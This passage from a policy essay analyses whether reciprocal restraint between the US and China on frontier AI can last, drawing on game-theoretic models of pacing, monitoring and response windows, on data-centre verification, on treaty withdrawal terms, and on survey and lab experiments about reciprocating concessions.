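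A decisive lead undermines the threat of retaliation because the victim may no longer be able to carry it out. Suppose an exploiter that cheats has a probability *q* of winning permanently before its rival responds. If it wins, it collects 5 in every later round, and if it fails, permanent retaliation leaves it with 1 a round. With the payoffs from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cheating is the better choice whenever *q* is above 1 − 1/(2*w*). This threshold is 38% when *w* is 0.8 and 44% when it is 0.9, and it never exceeds 50%, however patient the exploiter is. Patience normally supports cooperation, but here it also makes permanent dominance more valuable.

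A shared disaster has the opposite effect, because a state that races endangers itself as well as its rival.

### Pacing when a disaster would ruin both sides

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may happen at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. Until a disaster happens, a company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so both companies' profits rise when they advance together.

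A company that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Pacing means slowing the growth of frontier AI so that safety work can keep up. In the model, two companies that are level advance to the threshold and then move up with it as it rises. If one is ahead, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader chooses when to slow down and wait.

Profits grow at a rate of α − β if both companies race and *g*(α − β) if both pace. Racing adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth, but it exposes both companies to the disaster hazard, the chance per year of a disaster if none has happened yet. A 10% hazard reduces the expected value of future profits by as much as a 10-point cut in growth, so joint pacing is worth more when the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β). The hazard may rise as the companies move further above the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the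 constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual hazard.

For example, let α be 0.4 a year, β 0.2 and *g* one half. Profits then grow by 20% a year if both companies race and 10% if both pace. If the companies discount future profits at 30% a year, pacing is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10), or 5 times current annual profit. Racing is worth 6.7 times annual profit if the hazard is 5%, exactly 5 times if it is 10%, and 4 times if it is 15%.

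A leader loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. If it slows while the rival races, it gives up (1 − *g*)α, or 20% a year in the example, because the rival's progress continues to reduce the leader's profits. Constant racing therefore remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing its strategy alone, until the effective hazard exceeds a second cutoff of 20%.

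| Effective hazard in the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing; companies that are level at the threshold will not pace for ever |
| 10% to 20% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing, but not constant racing |

In the middle range, the companies are in much the same position as two states in an assurance game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down and gets no response ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. The loss is small, but a leader that expects no response has no reason to accept it.

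A high hazard does not guarantee restraint either. If AI is already far above the threshold, the leader may do best to race forever, because waiting for safety work would mean giving up too much growth while existing systems remained dangerous. Faster safety research helps by lowering both cutoffs. If *g* were three quarters instead of one half, the cutoffs would fall to 5% and 10%, and a hazard of 8% would be enough to sustain pacing, where previously it allowed only racing.

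The players in this model are profit-maximising companies, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments may care more than companies about their position relative to a rival, which would bring β closer to α. If β were 0.35 in the example, the lower cutoff would drop to 2.5%, but the upper one would stay at 20%. Such governments would gain little if both raced, but could still find it hard to stop.

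Two other features of the model fit governments poorly. Pacing requires the leader to let the follower catch up, which an American president determined to stay ahead would probably refuse to do. The model also includes the shared disaster but leaves out the decisive lead, because being ahead brings only higher profits and never permanent control.

### How hidden progress weakens pacing

So far, each company has seen the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model and the model creates neither profit nor danger. A company that secretly races throughout the lag builds a lead that it keeps even if its rival starts racing on discovering the deception. Companies can therefore sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. Applying their formula to the example above, and assuming the hazard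 is the same at any level above the threshold, gives these limits.

| Disaster hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 11% a year | 6 months |
| 12% a year | 13 months |
| 15% a year | 3.1 years |
| 18% a year | 7.1 years |

Pacing can last with any lag if the danger is 20% or more, but it cannot last at all if the danger is below 10%. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely great enough to make pacing worthwhile. Independent evaluators could shorten the lag if their findings reached the rival.

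Real systems can do harm before their developers deploy them. A company that raced in secret might therefore face the danger before it earned any profit. That would make cheating less tempting than in the table, but more dangerous for everyone if it happened.

### An agreement with a clock

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a victim can always start racing again, though it may never recover the lost ground. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks when a response would come too late. The response window is the time a state has to act on a rival's secret violation before the violation becomes decisive.

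Gan imagines a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The two countries agree to stop improving AI capabilities for 36 months while continuing safety research. If the follower cheats, it advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, or picking up methods the leader has already developed.

Diffusion explains why a follower six months behind could need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Suppose diffusion provides 80% of the follower's progress and its own research 20%. While the leader keeps moving, the follower always has more to learn from it and stays six months behind. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the follower has less left to learn. Just before it catches up, the follower has only its own research to rely on and moves at a fifth of its original speed. In a simplified version of the model, the catch-up time divided by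 the original lead is (1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u*, where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead.

Gan, however, took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then worked out how much diffusion would make them consistent. The model therefore does not predict the 12 months, and nobody has measured that amount of diffusion. The six-month lead at least looks plausible for the two countries most likely to sign such an agreement, since Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

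The window shrinks because both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that, because of diminishing returns, research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips to close the same gap. It would need 12 months to catch up at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. A monitoring system that reliably found violations within ten months would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later, even though the visible gap had not changed.

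### Why cooperation ends at month 18.9

Gan next asks whether both governments would accept such a pause and keep to it. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each government, an unanswered secret advance 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. If monitors discover a secret advance in time, the other government restarts its programme and both get 1.0. If the probability of timely discovery is *c*, cheating is worth 1.0*c* + 3.2(1 − *c*) on average, which is no better than the 2.5 from mutual restraint when *c* is at least 32%.

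Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even when it is far from certain to detect it. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so few rivals would feel reassured. The two countries would need six times as much monitoring to have a 90% chance of discovering a violation within the first 12-month window. At Gan's prices, this would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

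A shorter window requires more monitoring to keep the chance of discovery at 32%. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating (2.5 instead of 1.0), so it will not pay more than that for monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 buys enough monitoring to find a continuing violation in 18 months on average. That is sufficient only while the window is at least 6.9 months, which it is until month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for it.

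Gan also tests a stronger agreement, in which the follower does as much safety research as the leader and inspectors verify it. Under this agreement, mutual restraint carries a 6.8% risk of catastrophe instead of 10%, so restraint is worth more and cheating is relatively less tempting. Cooperation lasts until month 25.5, if verifying the safety research adds no cost.

With monitoring at half the price, cooperation still holds at month 31.8, when just over four months of the pause remain. From then on, a follower that began to cheat could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart, so the question the model was built to answer no longer arises.

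### Which assumptions set the date

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, and some matter far more than others. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The two dates for the value of strategic control come from applying Gan's formulas to new values, and the other dates are Gan's.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
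| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Strategic control is worth 3 instead of 4 | About 30 |
| Strategic control is worth 5 instead of 4 | About 14 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The victim needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60% of the control in an open race instead of half | 2.9 |
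| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research | Never starts |
| The leader could also cheat faster as its chips accumulate | 12.4 |
| The full-speed takeoff, from automated coding to AI better than top experts, lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

The speed of AI progress barely affects the date the window closes. The price of monitoring and the value of control can move that date by a year or prevent an agreement, and Gan says no evidence shows what to assume for either. The window still shrinks under these changes, but the month it closes varies. The shrinking depends on growth in computing power. If the agreement also stopped the follower from adding chips, its catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause.

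Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that stays paused for all 36 months. But the leader still reaches the final milestone first, because after restarting it advances much faster than the follower can on its own. The deception would be worthwhile only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it for an attack.

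Fear of disaster gives both sides a reason to hold back, as it does for Fudenberg and Koh's companies, but it can also make retaliation too frightening to carry out. In the underlying scenario, an open race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, twice the 40% in Gan's payoffs. At 80%, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so no amount of monitoring would deter a follower that knew this. As safety research accumulates, racing becomes less deadly and the leader's threat to restart becomes believable, but cooperation can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risks are much lower, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that neither side will pay for monitoring beyond the first few days.

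### When monitoring is itself a threat

Gan's monitoring cost includes money and staff, but not the information that monitoring reveals. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) regard this exposure as the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state monitors another that could arm in secret. An agreement must provide enough transparency to deter the monitored state from cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to use what it has learned to attack or arm itself.

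Under their condition for deterrence, faster-moving technology requires more reliable monitoring. Suppose that each attempt to cheat lowers the cheat's payoff by 0.5 and has a 20% chance of success, and that success is worth 10 more than punishment. The temptation to cheat is then 0.20 × 10 − 0.5, or 1.5. Suppose also that compliance can bring a reward of at most 4, which the cheat forfeits if monitors catch it or if it succeeds and so reveals itself. To deter cheating, monitors need a 22% chance of catching each attempt. If the chance of success doubles to 40%, they need a 79% chance.

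If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach some agreement, even if one could arm very quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the slower state would learn of a breach immediately and be no worse off than without an agreement, and both would have saved the cost of an arms race until then. A short response window therefore prevents an agreement only when monitoring good enough to compensate for it is too expensive or reveals too much besides compliance.

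Inspections usually reveal more than whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections of the 1990s because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but without those inspections other governments could not be sure of this, and their doubt contributed to the 2003 war.

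Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. The arms races Coe and Vaynman studied, including the Cold War, account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how much was at stake, but these are only a few rivalries, and Coe and Vaynman chose them as well as proposing the theory.

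The trade-off looks severe for AI. Coe and Vaynman expect the most trouble when inspectors must look for something that is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian equipment, and that is kept near other secrets. AI chips often meet all of these conditions. Governments also want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian benefits. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) trace this dilemma across many kinds of weapon in *Dual Use Deception*.

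Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are safer for a country with a free press and civilian-run sites than for one whose government keeps much secret. The same inspection rules could therefore be riskier for China than for the United States, although laboratories in both countries hold models and methods that a rival would like to copy.

### What inspectors could find today

Verification is most advanced for large data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how detection becomes harder as a site shrinks, measuring size in equivalents of the H100, an advanced Nvidia AI chip.

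| Size of site | Continuous power | Outward signs | Prospects for detection if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building | Satellites can usually find it |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of hospitals and supermarkets | Much harder |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | None; the site fits in a 12-metre container | Very poor |

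The line at 10,000 rests on one study, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a determined state could also hide its sites. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be hard to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) investigates whether states could train frontier models in data centres under the sea and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them.

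Sales records and company documents help fill the gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

New chips are much easier to track than existing ones because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Inspectors could track every new chip from the factory, or governments could halt production. A chip freeze, which would stop Gan's clock, is therefore one of the easier terms of an agreement to verify, at least until a country builds a secret factory.

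Research is harder to police than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers found about half of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Testing whether an idea works in a large model takes many more chips, so inspectors have a better chance of detecting it.

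Scher compares 28 ways of checking compliance with restrictions on research. Governments could start using whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work right away, but most methods of checking what a chip is doing still need development. Whistleblowers are useful because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and a secret project would need some of them. This advantage would disappear if AI systems took over the research, because a government could then run a secret programme with chips and hardly any people.

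### How an agreement ends

A government is more likely to join an agreement that it can leave, but the agreement is worth less to it if a rival can leave too. Finke examined how eight earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment handle withdrawal. None states the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and its limits could end. They mostly set out what happens when a country wants to leave early.

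Some of those departures caused lasting disputes. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still do not recognise its withdrawal. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause on "extraordinary events", citing the threat of attacks by terrorists and rogue states.

Finke proposes that NATO members and China sign a five-year cap on the computing power used to train a model. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the cap. These would have to cover AI escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the cap by two years or let it lapse. Finke rejects a simple expiry date because, although easy to verify, it would not depend on whether the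 danger had passed, and developers could prepare to start racing on that date.

Any member could withdraw with four months' notice after an extraordinary event. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Members would therefore have time to react if a country outside the agreement began to build one.

If a notice period also bound the victim of a violation, a government that discovered cheating would have to wait four months before restarting. In Gan's model, that delay would cut the life of the agreement from 18.9 months to about four. Negotiators would need a separate rule that let a government restart at once when monitors had found a serious breach. They would also have to settle who decided whether a breach had happened, since a state that wanted to race could otherwise accuse its rival and leave.

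### Whether small steps survive

Pessimists can argue that these problems reinforce each other. In Gan's scenario, the follower does as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would support. If the leader used a million H100-equivalents, an equally efficient follower would need about 17,000, which is within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might manage to hide. Inspectors with enough access to find such a site might learn more than the host would accept. If the advance proved decisive, there would be no later chance to punish it. On this view, reciprocity works for tariffs and warships, where a victim can recover, but not for frontier AI.

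This argument is convincing against a long, complete pause with little monitoring, but weaker against short pauses. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would need 12 months to catch up. Even if nobody monitored it, it could narrow the gap but not overtake the leader during a pause of less than a year. The countries could then renew the pause, but because computing power would keep growing, the second term would have to end within about 8.6 months and the third within about 6.5. Each renewal would also have to wait for an inspection capable of finding a secret programme, because otherwise a series of short pauses would be as dangerous as one long pause.

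A smaller commitment is easier to enforce when it shrinks the prize for cheating more than it shrinks the value of the agreement. If every payoff and cost in the example based on Coe and Vaynman's model were halved, monitors would need exactly the same chance of catching a cheat. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a state that is good at making nuclear weapons. It would need less monitoring under an agreement that allowed it a hundred weapons than under one that allowed none, because a few hidden weapons would matter much less.

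Some AI commitments have this property. A government that secretly failed to report an accident would gain little military advantage, whereas its rival would benefit a good deal from honest reports. A limit on the largest data centres would be harder to evade than a ban on research, and satellites could do much of the checking without inspectors. Tense relations need not prevent such agreements. An analysis in War on the Rocks found that arms control has been possible in bad times as well as good.

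The easiest limits to check may do the least to reduce the danger. A cap on large data centres would leave governments free to look for better methods on small clusters, and those methods would eventually let them build more capable systems within the cap. But the cap could still slow the final and most expensive stage of development while researchers worked on tools to verify more. Reciprocity over visible, limited measures can therefore survive even if a full pause cannot, but its value depends on how much dangerous progress still requires facilities the other side can see.

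## Matching, smaller, larger and softening responses

Suppose China opens four of its AI laboratories to outside evaluators, who may test models still in training. The United States could open four of its own, which would be a matching response. Opening two would be a smaller response, and opening six a larger one. The United States could also keep its laboratories closed and relax a control on chip exports to China. That would be a softening response, because the United States would ease pressure on China without adopting the same safety measure. It could also offer nothing in return.

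Game theorists mostly ignore these differences, since a player in their standard games either cooperates or doesn't. *Deescalating a Trade War* (Quek and Yeung, 2026) sorts replies in kind by their perceived size. Suppose China opens four laboratories and the United States opens two in return. If Americans think their two are worth China's four, they will regard the reply as a match, while people in China may regard it as half of what they gave.

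Quek and Yeung point out that unequal exchanges are ordinary in trade. In the Uruguay Round, a set of world trade talks that ended in 1994, India cut its tariffs by about 6% in return for cuts of little more than 1% on its exports. Hong Kong had no tariffs to cut and still gained reductions of nearly 2.5%. When the United States began lowering tariffs under a law of 1934, European governments kept quotas and exchange controls, so American exporters did not at first get equal access in return. Trade still became more open, so cooperation does not always need an exact match, although tariffs can at least be compared in a common unit.

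### What counts as an equal reply

AI safety measures are hard to compare when one side is ahead. Suppose China has ten frontier laboratories and the United States has five, but the American laboratories own far more chips. If each country opens four of its laboratories, the American response can look equal, generous or stingy, depending on how it is measured.

| Yardstick | China | United States | How the American reply looks |
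|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories opened | 4 | 4 | Matching |
| Share of the country's laboratories opened | 40% | 80% | Larger |
| Methods exposed that the other side lacks | Few | Many | Larger |
| Chips left outside the inspections | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | Partial |

The two governments could disagree in good faith. American officials would stress the methods that a less advanced rival might learn from the evaluators. Chinese officials would stress the million chips that no outsider can check, which could train a more dangerous model than anything China has. The wider the gap in capability between the two countries, the more these measures differ.

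People may not even agree on who is ahead. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead. But when Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed American adults in June, men, women, Republicans and Democrats all named China as the leader more often than the United States. The overall margin was three to one, although many people weren't sure. A voter who thinks China leads should see Chinese inspections as the bigger concession, and might welcome a four-for-four exchange that an American official would consider too generous. The same voter might also be more alarmed by any American slowdown.

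### Replies to a tariff cut

Quek and Yeung avoided the problem of units by using dollars. In April and May 2023 they surveyed 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese. All of them read that in 2025 their countries were fighting a trade war that was costly to both. One country then removed tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods. The other removed tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion in return, or kept all its tariffs. Either country could go first, which made eight scenarios. Each respondent read one scenario and said whether they approved of how their own country had handled the situation.

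The surveys ran in parallel, so each scenario has an approval rate from both publics.

| Reply to a $100 billion cut | Americans, when the US replies | Chinese, when China replies | Americans, when China replies | Chinese, when the US replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 70% | 60% | 63% |
| Partial ($50 billion) | 69% | 84% | 63% | 67% |
| Matching ($100 billion) | 72% | 77% | 79% | 76% |
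| Larger ($150 billion) | 67% | 79% | 77% | 76% |

Every size of reply had majority support in the country that made it, from 67% to 72% in the United States and from 77% to 84% in China. Only 45% of Americans approved when their government ignored a Chinese offer, the only result in the table below half. In China, 70% approved when their government gave nothing back, and the difference between that and the 77% who approved of a matching reply could be due to chance.

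Some American politicians and analysts oppose concessions because they expect China not to return them, and Chinese officials have the same worry about the United States. These results suggest that public opinion would not stop either government from replying. Republicans approved less than Democrats in every scenario, but they too preferred any reply in kind to none.

Quek and Yeung defined nationalists as people who rated their own country as clearly superior to others. In both countries, nationalists mostly backed their government whatever it did, and other respondents imposed nearly all of the penalty for ignoring an offer. A leader who depends on nationalist voters could therefore accept a rival's concession without reciprocating and lose little political support.

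The evidence on larger replies is harder to interpret. Approval of giving China $150 billion in return for $100 billion was only five points lower than approval of a match, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier experiment by the same two researchers suggested the drop would be larger. In it, 850 Americans rated a plan to lift import limits that would benefit both sides. Learning that the Chinese would gain more than Americans lowered their support by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.29 when the partner was an unnamed country. People may judge the answer to a concession differently from a fresh deal, but with only about 230 people in each group, the later study could also have missed a real drop in approval of several points.

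Other experiments that Quek and Yeung review are less encouraging. Chilton, Milner and Tingley found people more willing to punish a country that restricted foreign takeovers than to reward one that relaxed its restrictions. Schweinberger and Sattler found that Americans, Australians and Germans would generally reciprocate an ally's tariff cut but were less willing to reciprocate an adversary's. Respondents to the 2023 survey were all told in a preamble that the trade war hurt both countries, which may explain some of the difference. Many American voters do not believe that tariffs hurt both countries. The equivalent preamble for AI would be that the race endangers both sides, a point on which governments disagree.

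### Giving half and getting half

The clearest result is that a partial reply lowered approval when the rival made it, but made little difference when people's own country did. When their own country answered $100 billion with $50 billion, 69% of Americans and 84% of Chinese approved, about as many as approved of a matching or larger reply. When the rival replied with half, approval fell from 79% to 63% among Americans and from 76% to 67% among Chinese. Approval in the country that had gone first was not statistically higher when it got half than when it got nothing.

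A government that looks only at its own polls will underestimate the harm a partial reply does. If China answers an American cut with one half as large, the Chinese public is at least as pleased as it would have been with a match. But the American president who made the offer loses 16 points of approval at home.

Quek and Yeung offer two explanations, though the experiment was not designed to test either. People may sort replies into "at least as much as we gave" and "less than we gave", and pay little attention to the amount within each group. They may also give more weight to what their side gives than to what it receives, so they see their own $50 billion as generous and the same amount from the rival as cheating.

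Self-interest can't fully explain these views. A selfish citizen would most like to receive $100 billion and give nothing, but Americans liked that outcome least. Some of them objected to unfairness even when it favoured them. Of the 58 Americans who disapproved of their own country's partial reply, 50 gave a usable reason, and 32 of those wrote about inequality or unfairness. The objectors were a small minority, though, and most Americans who read about the unequal exchange were content with it.

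The experiment ended after one exchange, and nobody said whether they would support a second tariff cut. A public that felt cheated would probably resist another offer, but this is a guess. Even after a partial reply, 63% of Americans approved of the first move, which would leave a determined government some room to try again.

### Steady and erratic cooperation

Governments usually see a series of moves before they have to make a large decision. In the working paper *Patterns of Cooperation and Public Opinion on Rapprochement*, Han and Chadefaux (2026) tested whether the course of a rival's cooperation matters as well as the total. Between July and September 2025, 2,324 American adults read a scenario about tension in the South China Sea in 2028. In five of the six versions, the two governments held talks and China then cut its artillery facilities there from 120 to 57 between May and December.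 Four of these versions described the pace of the cuts as steady, increasing, declining or inconsistent and showed it on a graph. The fifth gave only the totals. In the sixth, there were no talks and China kept all 120 facilities.

Respondents then predicted whether China would add or remove facilities in the following year, and said whether the United States should add to or reduce the 80 warships it had in the area. In the table, a score of 1 would mean that everyone chose a reduction, and −1 that everyone chose an increase.

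| What China did | Expected Chinese reduction next year | Support for reducing the American fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Removed nothing, with no talks | −0.41 | −0.29 |
| Removed 63, pace not described | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Removed 63 at a steady pace | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Removed 63 at an increasing pace | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Removed 63 at a declining pace | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Removed 63 at an inconsistent pace | 0.45 | 0.03 |

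China's 63 removals drew a much weaker response when they were erratic than when they were steady. Compared with no cooperation, steady removals raised support for reducing the fleet by 0.56, while erratic removals raised it by 0.32, which is more than two-fifths less. Respondents who read about steady removals wanted to withdraw about two and a half more ships than those who read about erratic removals.

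On the question about the fleet, this looks more like a penalty for erratic or falling cooperation than the reward for steady or rising cooperation that Han and Chadefaux describe. People who knew only the totals were as willing to withdraw ships as people who read about a steady or increasing pace. Those who knew only the totals seem to have assumed that cooperation was going well.

Some of the penalty may be sensible. If China removed many facilities in spring and few by December, the best forecast for next year is low. The wording could also have made the effect stronger than it would be in practice, because respondents read the word "inconsistent" and did not have to find the pattern themselves. A companion study in South Korea has so far shown that people's views of real events are hard to change. It describes North Korea's cooperation in 2018 in different ways, and in a first pilot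 the descriptions did not effectively change how respondents saw it. Han and Chadefaux have since rewritten the descriptions and do not yet have final results.

Honest cooperation on AI could easily look erratic or declining. Developers publish safety tests when they release models, so the results arrive in bursts. A government that opened four laboratories in January and none afterwards would appear to be losing interest. It could open one each quarter instead, but an exploiter could schedule its concessions just as carefully.

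Imperfect monitoring would make the problem worse. If a rival takes one step a month and monitors have an 80% chance of noticing each step on time, their chance of seeing an unbroken record over seven months is 0.8⁷, or 21%. In the South China Sea scenario, by contrast, respondents knew exactly how many facilities China had left.

### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han studied a game closer to AI development, which people played for money. Two players each ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. If both were safe they earned 1 point each, if both were unsafe they earned 2 each, and if they differed the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was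 ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 each for a tie. But a winner could lose everything, and that risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Playing safe in this game benefits a player only by reducing the risk at the end, never within a single round. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who are always safe finish with 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe average about 27. But a player who is unsafe once against an always-safe opponent averages about 103, and the opponent about 9, because a half-step lead wins the whole prize at little risk. Over the whole race, the players therefore face something close to a prisoner's dilemma. With a maximum risk of 10%, the dilemma disappears because two players who are always unsafe average 61, slightly more than two who are always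 safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected less unsafe play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rate was 56% in both groups. They also expected people who liked gambling to play less safely, but participants' choices among six gambles in a separate task did not predict how they played. After seeing that behaviour differed from their model, they added the 10% group, in which 64% of choices were unsafe.

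The findings about rivals come from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. For a player who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either move, this raises the probability of choosing unsafe development from 50% to 70%. Since the game has only two moves, players were also more likely to choose safe development after an opponent's safe move than after an unsafe one.

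This result is less secure than it sounds, because some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. That would make the two players' choices similar even if neither was responding to the other. In the registered analysis, which allowed for such differences between pairs, the odds rose by only about a third for a player who had just been safe, and the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the associations do not show that one move caused the next.

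The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, although it gave the paper its title. After a round in which both players had been safe, those further behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. It could also arise without any fear of losing. Only winners can suffer the setback, so a player with no hope of catching up risks nothing by being unsafe. A country that was behind in AI would not have this protection if an accident harmed everyone.

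Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later gave the same game to seven language models and compared them with the human players over the first five rounds, in *Humans Are More Diverse*. The models' rates of unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and the human rate was 56%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but nothing about the race strongly predicted its choices, whereas human choices depended mainly on the opponent's last move. Among the models, Claude Sonnet 5's choices depended most on the opponent, while GPT-5-nano's depended more on the gap between the players.

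Officials who used language models to rehearse a rival's response could therefore get a realistic average from a model that wasn't reciprocating. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

### Surveys about restraint on AI

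There appears to be no published survey experiment in which people judge how one country should respond when another restrains its AI, though a little-known one may exist. Polls measure how Americans feel about restraint in general, but their questions don't specify what China does.

Survey answers about AI rules and US leadership depend heavily on the question. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter rules on AI even at the risk of losing the country's lead. But RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports strong support for staying ahead, especially among people who know AI applications well. Many people probably want both stricter rules and the lead, and would have to choose only if a real offer were made.

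*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an older experiment from January 2019, found the same mixture. Americans considered two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened an arms race. The other was that it should cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average people agreed weakly with both, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated.

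Some respondents had first read a short news article. An article warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war reduced agreement with the call for military investment by 27%, while articles appealing to nationalism or common humanity had little effect. None of the articles described a Chinese concession, so the experiment tested arguments for cooperation but did not test reciprocity. On average, respondents put the chance that the two countries could cooperate on keeping AI aligned with human values at 48%, the highest of the issues they considered.

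Quek and Yeung's design would be fairly easy to adapt to AI. American and Chinese respondents could read that one country had opened four laboratories and that the other had opened six, four, two or none. In another version, the second country could respond by relaxing its chip controls or, if it were China, its controls on mineral exports. A version without numbers could test what each public assumes.

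### Answering with chips

None of these experiments tests a softening response. In a trade war, a government that cuts a tariff both replies in kind and eases the pressure, so the tariff results can't separate the two. On AI, a president could ease the pressure without replying in kind, for example by relaxing a chip control but not letting evaluators into American laboratories.

Both sides could be better off if the United States relaxed a chip control instead of opening its laboratories. Suppose that opening the laboratories would make the United States lose 5 units of value and China gain 3, while relaxing the chip control would make the United States lose 2 and China gain 6. TC260's framework defines AI safety so broadly that Chinese officials might even count the relaxed control as a reply in kind.

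But the chips would not make American AI safer. Evaluators would work in only one country, and the other would have given chips in exchange for their access. Like any reward in chips, this would also help an exploiter race if it later broke its word. A softer tone would avoid that danger, but an exploiter could offer one just as easily.

Americans would probably be reluctant to support a concession on chips. In a May 2026 poll of 1,000 people by American Compass, an advocacy think tank, 70% chose the statement that the Communist Party controls both China's companies and its military, so helping one can help the other. The other 30% thought it possible to do business with the companies while avoiding the military. Republicans were the most likely to choose the first statement, at 76%, but 64% of Democrats did too. The poll offered only these two choices and did not cover what people would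 accept in return for a Chinese safety measure. In the tariff experiment, most Americans were willing to give something back after China made an offer.

### From tariffs and warships to frontier AI

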